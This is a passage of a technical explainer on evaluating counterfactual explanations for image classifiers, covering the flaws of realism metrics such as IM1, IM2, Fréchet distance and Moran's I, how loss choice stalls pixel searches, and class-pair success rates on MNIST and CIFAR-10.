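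IM1 is the ratio of two autoencoders' errors in redrawing an image, so it doesn't show how large those errors are. The score is about 1 if both errors are 2, and also about 1 if both autoencoders fail badly, with errors of 40. A shape halfway between a 4 and a 9 could therefore receive the same score as a patch of noise.

The autoencoders may also be too good at redrawing digits they weren't trained on. Schut and colleagues used autoencoders that compress 784 pixels into 196 numbers. This compression is mild, so an autoencoder trained only on 4s may still redraw a 9 tolerably well. That would help explain why so many published scores are close to 1.

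Van Looveren and Klaise's other measure, IM2, compares the target-class autoencoder with one trained on all the digits:

$$\text{IM2}(x') = \frac{\|AE_t(x') - AE(x')\|_2^2}{\|x'\|_1 + \epsilon}.$$

IM2 is low when the two autoencoders reconstruct the image similarly. To test it, Schut and colleagues used real MNIST digits of the target class as examples of ideal edits and random images from EMNIST, a related collection that includes handwritten letters, as examples of poor ones. IM1 scores differed significantly between the two sets but IM2 scores did not, so the researchers left IM2 out of their evaluation.

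Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021), in *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals*, found that IM2 gave an almost completely black image a better score than a legible 8. Both autoencoders can reproduce a black image, so their outputs hardly differ, and a method could improve its score by erasing the digit.

IM2 also depends on the scale used for pixel brightness. When Hvilshøj and colleagues switched from a scale of −0.5 to 0.5 to one of 0 to 1 and retrained the autoencoders, the average IM2 for the same pixel edits rose from 0.0055 to 0.0246. The denominator probably explains most of the increase, because most of an MNIST image is black, and a black pixel adds 0.5 to the denominator on the old scale but nothing on the new one. Comparing IM2 scores from papers that use different scales is therefore meaningless.

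### Distance to real images

A more direct approach is to compare the edited image with real images of the target class. Altmeyer and colleagues average the distance to a sample *X* of them:

$$\text{impl}(x', X) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \text{dist}(x', x).$$

Lower values are better. Averaging over many images prevents one badly written 7 from making a bad edit look good. For pictures, the measure uses structural dissimilarity, which compares local brightness, contrast and pattern instead of individual pixels.

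On a simple MNIST network, the latent search averaged 0.301, the search from Schut and colleagues 0.303 and the plain pixel search 0.344, where lower is better. The Schut search scored almost as well as the latent search, even though it produced the adversarial-looking 7 and the latent search produced the believable one. On a convolutional network, the Schut search scored best, at 0.289, though its results varied much more than those of the other methods. Real 7s differ a great deal from each other, and this variation may hide the difference between a speckle and a proper stroke.

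The Fréchet distance compares whole sets of images. Researchers run real and edited images through a neural network, record the activity of a late layer and compare the means μ and covariance matrices Σ of the two sets:

$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|_2^2 + \mathrm{tr}\Bigl(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2\sqrt{\Sigma_1\Sigma_2}\Bigr).$$

The usual version uses activations from Inception, a network trained on photographs, while Hvilshøj and colleagues used a small digit classifier. The formula does not measure whether each image shows its target class, so a set of digits with the wrong labels can match the real test set closely if the images are barely altered copies of that set.

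*Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) uses a version that avoids part of this problem. It splits the originals and the edits into halves, compares the edits in one half with the originals in the other, and averages over ten repetitions. An edit then no longer benefits from resembling its own original, though a speckled 9 would still benefit from resembling 9s written by other people.

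### Tiny changes with good scores

Hvilshøj and colleagues compared the measures on edits from the plain pixel search, the prototype search, and a generative method that uses one invertible network to both classify and draw digits. They judged that the first two did a poor job of making realistic changes and that the generative method's digits looked better.

| Method | L1 plus L2 distance | IM1 | Fréchet distance | A second classifier agrees |
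|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pixel search | 16.1 | 0.99 | 50.2 | 73% |
| Prototype search | 42.8 | 0.99 | 308.4 | 38% |
| Generative method | 99.2 | 0.88 | 90.7 | 93% |

Lower is better in every column but the last. The plain pixel search had the best Fréchet distance as well as the smallest changes. In one example, an edited 7 that still looked like a 7 scored about ten times better on distance than one that had become a 9. The generative method scored best on IM1, as it should, but some individual images got misleading scores. A 1 turned into a 7 and a 1 turned into a 0 looked about equally realistic, yet the 7 scored twice as well, perhaps because the 0 has more white pixels to redraw.

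The generative method explained its own network, while the other two methods explained a different one, so the table partly compares classifiers. This matters little for the main finding that a measure of realism can give better scores to images that people find less realistic.

Results on photographs of faces were almost the reverse. The generative method now scored better on Fréchet distance (98, against 206 for the plain pixel search), while the pixel search scored slightly better on IM1 (0.98 against 1.03), so a measure that works on one dataset may mislead on another.

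The last column gives the oracle score, which Hvilshøj and colleagues proposed. It is the share of edited images that a separately trained network labels the same way as the classifier under study. They expected it to expose edits that work on only one network, and the generative method did score highest on both digits and faces. But 73 per cent of the plain pixel edits also carried over to the second digit network. After the change of brightness scale and retraining, the figure for the same edits was 48 per cent. Networks can share faint predictive patterns, so an edit may pass this test without making the image look any more like a digit.

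Later work has found similar problems. Chowdhury and colleagues observed that L1 distance, Fréchet distance and a standard measure of perceptual similarity ranked explanation methods in much the same order, and that adversarial examples could score well on all of them. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) notes that researchers had mostly judged image edits by the size of the change and the quality of the picture.

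*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) omits scores for realism and closeness. It argues that closeness "rewards the wrong thing", because an edit made of many tiny changes scores well but gives the user no information. It discards any edit if an independently trained classifier does not also assign it the new label.

### Edits that people draw and edits that people rate

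None of these measures requires anyone to look at the images. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) asked 42 computer science students to edit 50 MNIST digits that a network had misclassified. The students saw the wrong label and the right one, and could add or erase ink to help the program label the digit correctly.

The students changed the images much more than the plain pixel search, which barely changed them. Even the half who were told to make the smallest possible changes made larger edits than the pixel methods. The students added ink more often than they erased it, and their results resembled typical digits of the correct class.

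The students' edits scored 0.98 on IM1, barely different from the pixel search's 1.01. A latent search scored worst, at 1.04, although its digits looked well formed. Delaney and colleagues averaged the students' versions of each digit before scoring them, which may have smoothed out peculiarities of individual drawings.

A score means little in isolation. Edits made by people scored 0.98 on average here, while faint pixel edits scored 0.99 in the experiment by Hvilshøj and colleagues.

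In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) compared seven automatic measures with people's ratings. The measures included closeness to the original, closeness to real data and a version of the oracle score. For the ratings, they showed 167 people a selection from 85 edited records about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease, and asked whether each explanation was plausible, understandable and satisfying, among other questions.

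Only one measure correlated significantly with the combined ratings across all records, at 0.31. It compares the distance to real examples of the predicted class with the distance to the nearest other class. The other six correlations were below 0.1 in size. People preferred smaller edits for mushrooms, but for obesity they tended to prefer edits to more varied features. Models that combined several measures also predicted the ratings poorly.

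The datasets were all tables edited with the prototype search, and each had too few records to detect modest correlations, so the study can't show how well the measures work for digits. Together with Delaney and colleagues' results, though, it gives good reason to show people the pictures before trusting a score.

### Whether the visible stroke changed the answer

If people agree that an edited 9 is now a good 4, they have judged only the picture. IM1, IM2 and the distance to real images also depend only on the picture and the two class labels, not on the classifier under study. A digit-like result therefore does not show whether the classifier responded to the new shape or to a fainter change beside it.

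A classifier's label can stay the same when a changed stroke makes people see a different digit. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) turned a 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels, and some classifiers still labelled it a 3. Another test used a classifier that was mathematically guaranteed to keep its correct answer on 87 per cent of test digits under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. Tramèr and colleagues altered digits by hand within that limit so that most people saw a different digit. The classifier's label matched people's on 12 per cent of these images.

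In a related experiment with 40 human judges, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) reports that the classifiers that mislabeled such images gave them the original digit's label. Both experiments focused on classifiers built to resist small perturbations, and Tramèr and colleagues found ordinary classifiers less prone to this error. Still, the experiments show that a stroke can change which digit people see without changing a classifier's label.

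The way to find out is to split the edit and apply each part alone. Let *a* be the visible stroke, including any ink erased from the original, and *b* all the remaining changes. Let *s* be the logit for 4 minus the logit for 9. Running the classifier on four images (the original, the original with *a*, the original with *b*, and the full edit) gives

$$s(x+a+b) - s(x) = \underbrace{[s(x+a) - s(x)]}_{\text{stroke alone}} + \underbrace{[s(x+b) - s(x)]}_{\text{faint changes alone}} + I.$$

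The term *I* is the change in score that comes only from combining the two parts. It is zero for a linear classifier. In the earlier linear example, the smallest L2 edit raised the score by 4, of which the ten stroke pixels contributed about 1 and the background about 3.

For a deep network, *I* can be large. Suppose the original image scores −3 and the fully edited image scores +2, so the classifier's answer changes from 9 to 4. The table gives four possible results.

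| Score with stroke alone | Score with faint changes alone | What changed the answer |
|---|---|---|
| +1.5 | −2.8 | The stroke |
| −2.7 | +1.2 | The faint changes |
| +0.5 | +0.5 | Either part is enough |
| −1.5 | −1.5 | Only the combination |

If the parts of an edit work only in combination, the measured effect of each part depends on the order in which they are applied. Adding the stroke to the original raises the score by 1.5, but removing it from the full edit lowers the score by 3.5. Both numbers are worth reporting. Logits are better than probabilities for measuring these effects, because a probability near 0 or 1 barely changes even when the evidence changes a lot.

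The split requires judgement, and a procedure used by Tramèr and colleagues could help. To turn an 8 into a 3, they found the most similar 3 in the training set, aligned it with the 8, subtracted one image from the other and grouped the changed pixels into clusters. They then applied different subsets of the clusters to the 8 to find the smallest change that made people see a 3. The classifier could be tested on the same edited images. Whoever runs the test should choose the clusters before looking at the scores, because otherwise they could easily choose a split that favours the stroke.

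A stroke can also contain faint changes that are hard to see. The rough lines from Schut and colleagues' search vary in brightness from pixel to pixel, and this unevenness might affect the networks more than the shape does. Redrawing the same stroke smoothly and running the classifier again would separate the effects of shape and unevenness. Schut and colleagues judged their strokes by eye and by IM1, so the strokes may well have changed the ensemble's answer, but their results do not establish this. When an image generator draws the edit, every feature it changed needs the same test.

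*From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025) uses a measure that comes close to this test, called Counterfactual Transition. Unlike the realism scores, it measures how the edits affect the classifier, weighting each pixel by how much it changed. But it gives a single number between −1 and 1 and does not report separate effects for a stroke and the speckle around it.

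### Whether an unrealistic edit has missed the features

It is no safer to infer from a speckled edit that the classifier has learned nothing about 4s. *Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2019) describes a hypothetical classifier that separates pets from wild animals. Owners tend to photograph pets with phones, and professionals photograph wild animals with better cameras, so the classifier could learn to recognise traces of the camera. Adding phone-camera traces to a picture of a wolf would then change its answer to "pet". People would still see a wolf, and any measure of how much the picture resembled a pet would give the edit a poor score, even though the edit would have revealed exactly what the classifier had learned.

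Golan and colleagues also showed that digit classifiers can judge images very differently from people. They started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until two classifiers detected different digits, such as a 7 and a 3. They made these images for pairs drawn from nine classifiers, and showed 30 people 720 of them along with 100 ordinary test digits. When both classifiers in a pair had learned only to map images to labels, the images were mostly meaningless to people, even though the classifiers were confident. Adding pictures without digits to one classifier's training did not prevent this.

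A classifier's confidence that a speckled 9 is a 4 could come from a defect or from a predictive pattern that people cannot interpret. The relabelling experiments by Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues showed that networks learn such patterns. A realism score such as IM1 cannot distinguish the two causes, because two speckled 9s might receive the same score even if only one contained a pattern common to real 4s.

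## Slow searches and easily confused digits

The loss function alone can stall a search for a counterfactual edit, whatever features the classifier has learned. The time a search takes, and whether it reaches the target class, are therefore not reliable evidence of how easily the classifier confuses two digits. For example, a search from 9 to 4 could be slow or fail even if the classifier does not keep those digits well apart.

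### A flat start

The pixel search in the Alibi library minimises the squared gap between the target probability *p* and 1, plus a distance penalty. The search can only change *p* through the logits, and the slope of the softmax function with respect to the target logit $z_t$ is $p(1-p)$. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial (p-1)^2}{\partial z_t} = 2(p-1)\cdot p(1-p) = -2p(1-p)^2.$$

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, is $-\ln p$, and its slope with respect to the target logit is $-(1-p)$. The slope is negative, so raising the target logit lowers the loss.

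| Target probability *p* | Size of slope, squared-probability loss | Size of slope, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.000002 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.90 |
| 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.018 | 0.10 |

When only the source and target classes have appreciable probability, the gradient for each pixel is the slope of the squared loss with respect to the difference between the two logits, multiplied by the rate at which the pixel changes that difference. The slope is steepest when the target class has a probability of one third, and almost flat when that probability is near zero or one. A tiny slope therefore shrinks the whole edit, including the changes to the pixels that matter most.

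Suppose a classifier gives a clear 9 a one-in-a-million probability of being a 4. To reach the boundary between the two classes, the logit for 4 must rise by about 14 relative to the logit for 9. Suppose also that the gradient of the logit difference always has length 10, and that the search uses plain gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 and no distance penalty. With cross-entropy, the search crosses the boundary on its second step. With the squared loss, it needs about 50,000 steps to leave the flat region, while Alibi's default limit is 1,000 per round. Optimisers such as Adam avoid much of this delay by rescaling each step by the recent size of the gradient, but they do not change the balance between the loss and the distance penalty.

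None of this depends on what the classifier has learned. Multiplying all its logits by six doesn't change any image's label, the decision boundary, or the smallest edit from 9 to 4. But if the classifier gave a 9 a 0.1 probability of being a 4, that probability falls to about 0.000002, and the initial push on each pixel becomes about 7,000 times weaker.

Something similar happened with defensive distillation, a training method meant to protect networks from attack. It divides the logits by a constant during training, so the probabilities become extreme when the division is removed after training. Existing attacks succeeded 95 per cent of the time on ordinary networks but only 0.5 per cent on distilled ones. Carlini and Wagner then fooled the distilled networks on every image with attacks that used the logits directly.

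They also compared loss functions on a single undefended MNIST network, which makes the effect of the loss easy to isolate. One loss, $\max(0, 0.5-p)$, depends on the target probability $p$, as the squared loss does. Another was the largest non-target logit minus the target logit. For each of 1,000 images, they recorded the easiest wrong target, a random one and the hardest.

| Loss | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
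|---|---|---|---|
| Based on target probability | 86% | 55% | 24% |
| Based on logits | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The logit loss found nearby edits even for the hardest targets, where the probability-based search mostly failed. Someone who ran only the probability-based search might have concluded that this network had no nearby edits for most of those targets. Cross-entropy also succeeded every time, but its edits for random targets were about a quarter longer in L2 distance than those from the logit loss (4.35 against 3.47).

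Cross-entropy helps only if it is computed for the target class. A search that lowers the probability of the source class has a slope of $1-p_s$, which is nearly zero when the classifier is confident. The computer may even round $p_s$ to exactly 1, which makes the gradient zero. *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks* (2022) describes attacks that fail for this reason and recommends using logits instead. In *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020), an attack based on logits always succeeded on two small CIFAR-10 networks, while versions based on probabilities or cross-entropy failed on images whose loss was zero.

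### Penalties, steps and generators

The distance penalty makes the flat start worse. If brightening a pixel raises the logit difference at a rate of 1, and the target class has a probability of one in a million, the prediction loss has a gradient of magnitude only 0.000002 for that pixel. Alibi's L1 penalty starts with a weight λ of 0.1, so it cancels the change until λ has fallen by a factor of about 50,000.

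Lowering λ that far can make the search overshoot once it gets moving. Carlini and Wagner, who put the weight on the loss rather than the distance, found that a probability-based loss needed an average weight of about a million. The slope of such a loss averaged about $2^{-20}$, or one in a million, near the original image, but about one half at the closest adversarial example. A weight large enough to start the search was therefore far too large near the boundary, where the distance term had almost no effect and the search overshot. The tiny slope near the original image, which makes some searches fail, can thus also make successful edits longer than necessary.

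Small steps may reach the iteration limit before the label changes, and large steps may jump past a good solution. Running time is a poor guide to how similar two classes are. In Seldon's example with a 7, the search that ended in a 9, which Seldon calls the closest class, took 8.4 seconds, while the search forced towards 1 took 6.2 seconds, though each figure comes from a single run.

A latent search can also fail because it can return only images that its generator can produce. If the generator produces poor 4s, or the search cannot get from the code for this 9 to the code for a 4, the search will fail even though the classifier would classify many other images as 4s.

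### Prototypes as a shortcut

Van Looveren and Klaise sped up the pixel search by giving it a destination. They used an encoder, the half of an autoencoder that compresses an image into a short code, and proceeded as follows:

1. Run the classifier on a sample of training images and group them by predicted class.
2. Encode the original digit and all the sampled images.
3. In each class, find the *K* images whose codes are closest to the original's, and average those codes to get a prototype. The main experiment used *K* = 5.
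4. Choose the nearest prototype from a class other than the source class.
5. Add a penalty to the search that grows as the edited image's code moves away from that prototype.

The penalty is $\theta\,\|\text{ENC}(x+\delta) - \text{proto}\|_2^2$, where ENC is the encoder, δ is the edit and θ sets the penalty's weight. Its gradient doesn't pass through the softmax function, so it still gives the search a useful direction when the classifier is very confident. Without an encoder, a nearby training image of another class can serve as the prototype.

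They ran each version of the search on 500 test digits with three random seeds.

| Search | Time per edit | Gradient steps | IM1 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pixel search | 13.1 s | 5,158 | 1.56 |
| With an autoencoder penalty | 8.4 s | 2,380 | 1.36 |
| With prototypes | 3.1 s | 835 | 1.16 |
| With both | 2.3 s | 497 | 1.21 |
| Prototypes, without the classifier's loss | 1.9 s | 777 | 1.10 |

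The plain search spent most of its time looking for a suitable weight on the classifier's loss. That loss was a difference between two probabilities, which is also almost flat when the classifier is confident, so the problem Carlini and Wagner describe may well explain part of the delay.

The version in the last row was the fastest and had the best realism score, and its search does not use the classifier's gradient. It uses the classifier only to label the sampled images beforehand and to check after each step whether the edited image has left the source class. Omitting the gradient saves even more time when the search can only query the classifier, because it would otherwise have to estimate the gradient by nudging every pixel. In Alibi's *Counterfactuals guided by prototypes on MNIST*, one such search took 9 seconds without the classifier's loss and 894 seconds with it.

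This helps the search but limits what it can explain about a classifier. Two accurate digit classifiers would give nearly all the sampled images the same labels, so their prototypes would be nearly the same, and the search would draw much the same 4 for both. The stopping point could differ, but the strokes would come mainly from the encoder and the training images. The speed of the search and how good the result looks are therefore evidence about digits, but they provide little evidence about the features of one particular network.

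The stopping point can still be informative. In one of Alibi's examples, the search starts from a 7 whose nearest prototype is a 9 and stops early, at an image that is beginning to look like a 9 but that the classifier labels a 3. The prototype explains the resemblance to a 9, but the label 3 comes from the classifier alone.

### Five methods on every target class

Most tests of these methods use target classes that are easy to reach. Kenny and Keane (2020), in *On Generating Plausible Counterfactual and Semi-Factual Explanations for Deep Learning*, introduced a latent search called PIECE and reported that it always produced the desired edit. For a misclassified image, the target was the true label. Otherwise, they pushed the image away from its current class and used the first new class it entered as the target. Of their 163 MNIST images, 103 were either misclassified or only just classified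 correctly, so many probably already lay close to a decision boundary.

PIECE works on the features in the network's last layer before the class scores. For each feature, it estimates how its values are distributed among images that the network assigns to the target class. It then finds values in the original image that would be unusual for that class, with a probability below 0.05, and replaces them with the expected values wherever doing so favours the target class. Finally, it searches the codes of a GAN for an image whose features match the altered values.

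Kareem, Bosman and colleagues, in *Does Target Class Matter?* (2026), tried PIECE and four other methods on every possible target class. They edited 100 images per setting, using six MNIST networks with accuracies from about 95 to 99 per cent and three CIFAR-10 networks with accuracies from about 58 to 84 per cent. The other methods were:

- Alibi's plain pixel search.
- Alibi's prototype search, with an autoencoder penalty.
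- Min-Edit, which adjusts a GAN's code until the classifier gives the target label.
- C-Min-Edit, which does the same but also penalises distance from the original in the classifier's features.

A search counted as successful if it reached the requested class within its limits.

| Method | MNIST targets reached | MNIST images with at least one success | CIFAR-10 targets reached | CIFAR-10 images with at least one success |
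|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pixel search | 60.6% | 76.6% | 91.7% | 100% |
| Prototype search | 67.2% | 100% | 65.8% | 100% |
| Min-Edit | 61.7% | 97.6% | 98.5% | 100% |
| C-Min-Edit | 68.7% | 98.8% | 99.3% | 100% |
| PIECE | 27.2% | 78.8% | 75.5% | 99.0% |

PIECE's success rate fell from 100 per cent to 27.2 per cent, which shows how much easy targets can inflate a method's results. Easy targets do not explain the whole drop, because no target succeeded for about a fifth of the MNIST images. The networks, generators and time limits may also have differed from those in the original experiment.

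The pixel search's failures were concentrated on certain images. If it had any success on an image, it reached about seven of the nine targets on average, compared with about three for PIECE. Much of this concentration came from one MNIST network that Kareem and colleagues had to convert between software frameworks. It was the only network on which the pixel search failed for almost every image and target. If all six networks carried equal weight and this one contributed no successes, the pixel search reached about 73 per cent of targets on the other five and had at least one success on about 92 per cent of their images. On the same assumptions, the faulty conversion lowered the average share of targets reached by about 12 percentage points.

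Kareem and colleagues attribute the failures to three causes. Some searches reached their iteration limit. Others, especially the three that used a GAN, had a loss that kept rising, so they seem to have got stuck because their settings were too restrictive. Bugs in the original code probably caused some of the rest. Kareem and colleagues also suggest that a better GAN may explain why the latent searches did better on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 networks were also much less accurate, so their images may have been closer to a decision boundary.

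### Times, sizes and Moran's I

The MNIST results also show how much the ranking of methods depends on the measure. The times are presumably in seconds.

| Method | Time, all searches | Time, successful searches | L2 distance | IM1 | Similarity to real target images | Moran's I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pixel search | 54.7 | 66.2 | 5.4 | 1.60 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Prototype search | 111.4 | 96.0 | 23.7 | 1.08 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
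| Min-Edit | 19.4 | 9.6 | 15.8 | 3.46 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| C-Min-Edit | 33.8 | 20.7 | 15.7 | 3.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| PIECE | 28.5 | 10.6 | 15.5 | 3.03 | 0.57 | 0.70 |

The pixel search made by far the smallest edits on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 its average distance was 32.1, about twice PIECE's 15.3. The prototype search was the slowest method on both datasets, although prototypes had cut search time by at least three quarters in Van Looveren and Klaise's own test. On MNIST, successful Min-Edit and PIECE searches took at most half the average time for all searches with the same method, although the paper describes the difference between successful searches and all searches as minimal. A gap this large would be expected if many of the unsuccessful searches ran until they hit a limit.

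Moran's I is a statistic from geography that Kareem and colleagues propose as a check on whether an edited image has a sensible structure. For an image with *n* pixels of brightness $x_i$ and mean brightness $\bar x$,

$$I = \frac{n}{W}\cdot\frac{\sum_i\sum_j w_{ij}(x_i-\bar x)(x_j-\bar x)}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}.$$

The weight $w_{ij}$ is 1 if pixels *i* and *j* touch, including at the corners, and 0 otherwise, and *W* is the sum of the weights. A product is positive when two neighbours are both brighter or both darker than average. Large patches of similar brightness give a value near 1, random noise gives about 0, and a strongly alternating pattern gives a negative value.

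In one example, an image of a 7 had a Moran's I of 0.723. Of the four methods used to turn it into a 3, the three latent searches produced images that scored between 0.685 and 0.728. The prototype search produced one that scored 0.451, mainly because of a checkerboard pattern in a corner. Moran's I detected this flaw without a generator or an autoencoder.

The statistic is much less useful for detecting adversarial speckle. If a digit's pixel brightness has a standard deviation of 0.3, adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 increases the denominator by less than half a per cent and leaves the numerator about the same on average, so a score of 0.72 would barely change. This is consistent with the pixel search's average of 0.68, which is close to the scores of the latent searches. Calculating the statistic on the edit alone, instead of the finished image, would be a better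 test for scattered changes, although a compact edit can be adversarial too.

The established measures hardly agreed. IM1 had a rank correlation of 0.014 with similarity to real images of the target class across 22,877 MNIST edits, and −0.066 across 12,353 CIFAR-10 edits. The paper labels this similarity "implausibility", though it treats higher scores as better. Its correlation with Moran's I was 0.262 on MNIST and 0.17 on CIFAR-10. The averages also conflict, since the pixel search's digits are far more realistic than those from the three latent searches by IM1, but less realistic by the similarity measure.

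### Which digits turn into which

Kareem and colleagues also broke PIECE's MNIST results down by source and target class. Their online appendix has the tables for the other methods, including the pixel search. The rates below come from PIECE, which searches through a GAN's codes, so they may not hold for pixel edits.

| Edit | Success | Success without timeouts | Reverse edit | Success | Success without timeouts |
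|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 9 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 9 to 4 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| 5 to 6 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 6 to 5 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| 1 to 7 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 7 to 1 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| 0 to 7 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 7 to 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 1 to 0 | 0.14 | 0.30 |

Kareem and colleagues conclude that similar-looking digits are easier to turn into each other. They give 4 to 9 and 5 to 6 as easy edits and 0 to 7 as a difficult one. But in their own results, the rate from 0 to 7 is 0.31, slightly above PIECE's overall average of 0.27. The rate from 7 to 0 is 0.10, so they may have reversed the direction.

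The general conclusion also needs qualification. A 9 became a 4 no more often than it became an 8 (0.35), and a 7 became a 1 in only 0.18 of cases, although people can make that change by removing the top bar. Similarity doesn't easily explain why rates differ between directions, because a 4 resembles a 9 as much as a 9 resembles a 4, and both searches have to cross the same boundary. The rates could differ if typical 4s lie closer to that boundary than typical 9s, or if the GAN draws better 9s than 4s. Some rates may also be based on few images. All nine rates for edits that start from an 8 are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests about 15 images.

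The results of pixel searches also depend on the source and target classes. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) found that an attack on MNIST needed more distortion or succeeded less often for some class pairs than for others. It combined distortion and success rate into a "hardness" score for each pair. *Can Intelligent Hyperparameter Selection Improve Resistance to Adversarial Examples?* (2019) measured the average distance for each pair over 100 images, and got comparable distances from one representative image per class. Each representative had been chosen for having a typical distance, which makes the agreement less informative. In Carlini and Wagner's test of the logit loss, the average L2 distance was 1.94 for an image's easiest target class and 6.03 for its hardest.

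The class an untargeted search ends in depends on the search as well as the classifier. Van Looveren and Klaise tested each method on the same network and counted the results of more than 5,000 edits per method.

| Search | Ended as an 8 | Ended as a 9 | Ended as a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pixel search | 26% | 13% | 0.9% |
| With an autoencoder penalty | 52% | 11% | 0.1% |
| With prototypes | 12% | 20% | 1.7% |

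Adding the autoencoder penalty doubled the share of edits that ended as an 8, and replacing it with prototypes cut that share to less than a quarter. Depending on which row they saw, a reader might think that the network tends to confuse everything with an 8 or that it doesn't. Hardly any edits ended as a 1 with any of the three methods, which is a more robust result.

### What easy and difficult pairs can decide

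There are two possible explanations when a 4 is easy to edit into a 9. The classifier may respond to the loop at the top, and a short stroke is then enough because it turns the 4 into a real 9. Or the classifier may respond to faint patterns. Since 4s and 9s share most of their strokes, the network probably represents them in similar ways, perhaps with overlapping class directions, so a faint change could also be enough. In either case, we would expect small edits and a high success rate.

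For this pair too, the size of an edit doesn't show whether it is a new stroke or speckle spread over the whole image. Closing the top of a 4 to make a 9 might take five to twelve fully white pixels, an L2 distance of 2.2 to 3.5. Carlini and Wagner's average of 3.47 for random targets is in the same range, so a reader would have to look at the image to tell the two apart.

Pairs of digits that look different make a better test than pairs that are easily confused. To turn a 0 into a 1, a person would erase most of the ring and draw a line down the middle. If that means changing 100 pixels completely, the L2 distance is 10. An edit with an L2 distance of 2 is too small to do this, so if it changes the classification to 1, the classifier has responded to something that no reader would accept as a change of digit. Carlini and Wagner edited one image of each digit towards all nine wrong classes,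 and describe almost all of the 90 results as visually indistinguishable from the originals. Most pairs of digits do not look alike, so resemblance cannot explain why such small edits worked.

The pair shows only that the faint edit from 0 to 1 did not work by changing the shape. The edit could still have worked as a predictive pattern, through a defect or through interference. If a thorough search found no faint edit from 0 to 1, and its smallest successful edit erased the ring, the classifier would have to depend on something close to the shape that people see. That result would reveal more about the role of shape than any edit from 4 to 9.

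If a search finds no faint edit that makes the classifier read a 0 as a 1, such an edit may still exist. The probability-based search failed on most of its hardest targets, while a search with a better loss reached all of them. To conclude that no faint edit exists, researchers would need the same result from several losses and starting points, or an exact method.

A researcher could learn more by comparing the length of the smallest edit found with the distance to the nearest real image of the target class, across many pairs. If the classifier relied on strokes, the edits should get longer as the real digits become less alike, and they should be long enough to change those strokes. The threefold range in Carlini and Wagner's distances shows that some targets are much further away than others. But even if both measures ranked the pairs in the same order, that would not be enough to show that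 the classifier relied on strokes, because a network that relied on faint patterns might also keep similar digits closer together.

### The same features with a different last layer

Whether a search succeeds can change even when the features stay the same. In *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026) froze large pretrained image networks and trained only a linear classifier head on top. The frozen encoder turns each image into a vector of features, and the head scores each class with a weighted sum of those features. They then searched the feature space for a point with a different label, always targeting the class with the second-highest score, and stopped at a fixed distance from the original or after a fixed number of steps.

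For each encoder, they trained several heads on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random starting weights.

| Encoder (MNIST) | Range in accuracy between heads | Range in search success between heads |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1 point | 12 points |
| ViT-B/16 | 1 point | 22 points |
| DINOv2 | 3 points | 26 points |

The same search could often find an edit for one of these classifiers but fail much more often for another, even when the two had the same features and almost the same accuracy. When Gemou and colleagues increased the weight decay in the head, accuracy stayed nearly constant but the average distance to the boundary changed, and the search succeeded less often as that distance grew. They could predict success better when they also considered how far the original image was from real examples of the target class.

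Gemou and colleagues attribute this to different heads putting the boundary in different places relative to the data. The speed of the search may also account for some of the effect. Their search raises the target logit, and for a linear head the gradient of that logit is the target's weight vector, so the size of each step is proportional to that vector's length. Halving all the weights in a head would leave its labels and boundary unchanged but make every step half as long. With a fixed number of steps, some searches would then end before they succeeded. When they varied the step size and other settings, the ranking of models stayed broadly stable, though step size and the distance limit affected it more than the choice of optimiser did.

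The comparison between encoders is harder to interpret. On MNIST, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 differed by 1 point in accuracy and 65 points in search success. But every encoder had the same distance limit, and the same distance can be a large change in one network's features and a small change in another's. Retraining the head avoids this problem because the feature vectors stay the same.

The experiment shows that two classifiers can differ in how easily their answers change without having learned different features. The searches changed feature vectors rather than pixels, and there may be no image that the encoder maps to the point where a search ended. The results therefore do not show how much pixel edits would differ between the heads.

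## Classifiers whose pixel edits look like digits

Retraining a network's last layer can change how easily a pixel search succeeds. Adversarial training also changes the network's features, often so much that the same search produces strokes instead of speckle.

### Training against the worst perturbation

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ with the lowest average loss on the training images. Adversarial training minimises the average loss after the most damaging permitted change to each image:

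$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)\Bigr]$$

The set Δ usually contains every perturbation up to a fixed L2 or L-infinity size. The inner maximum is too hard to compute exactly for a deep network, so *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) approximates it with projected gradient descent. Each training round attacks the current network, then adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the attacked images correctly. The best MNIST network trained this way stayed above 89 per cent accurate against the strongest attacks tested.

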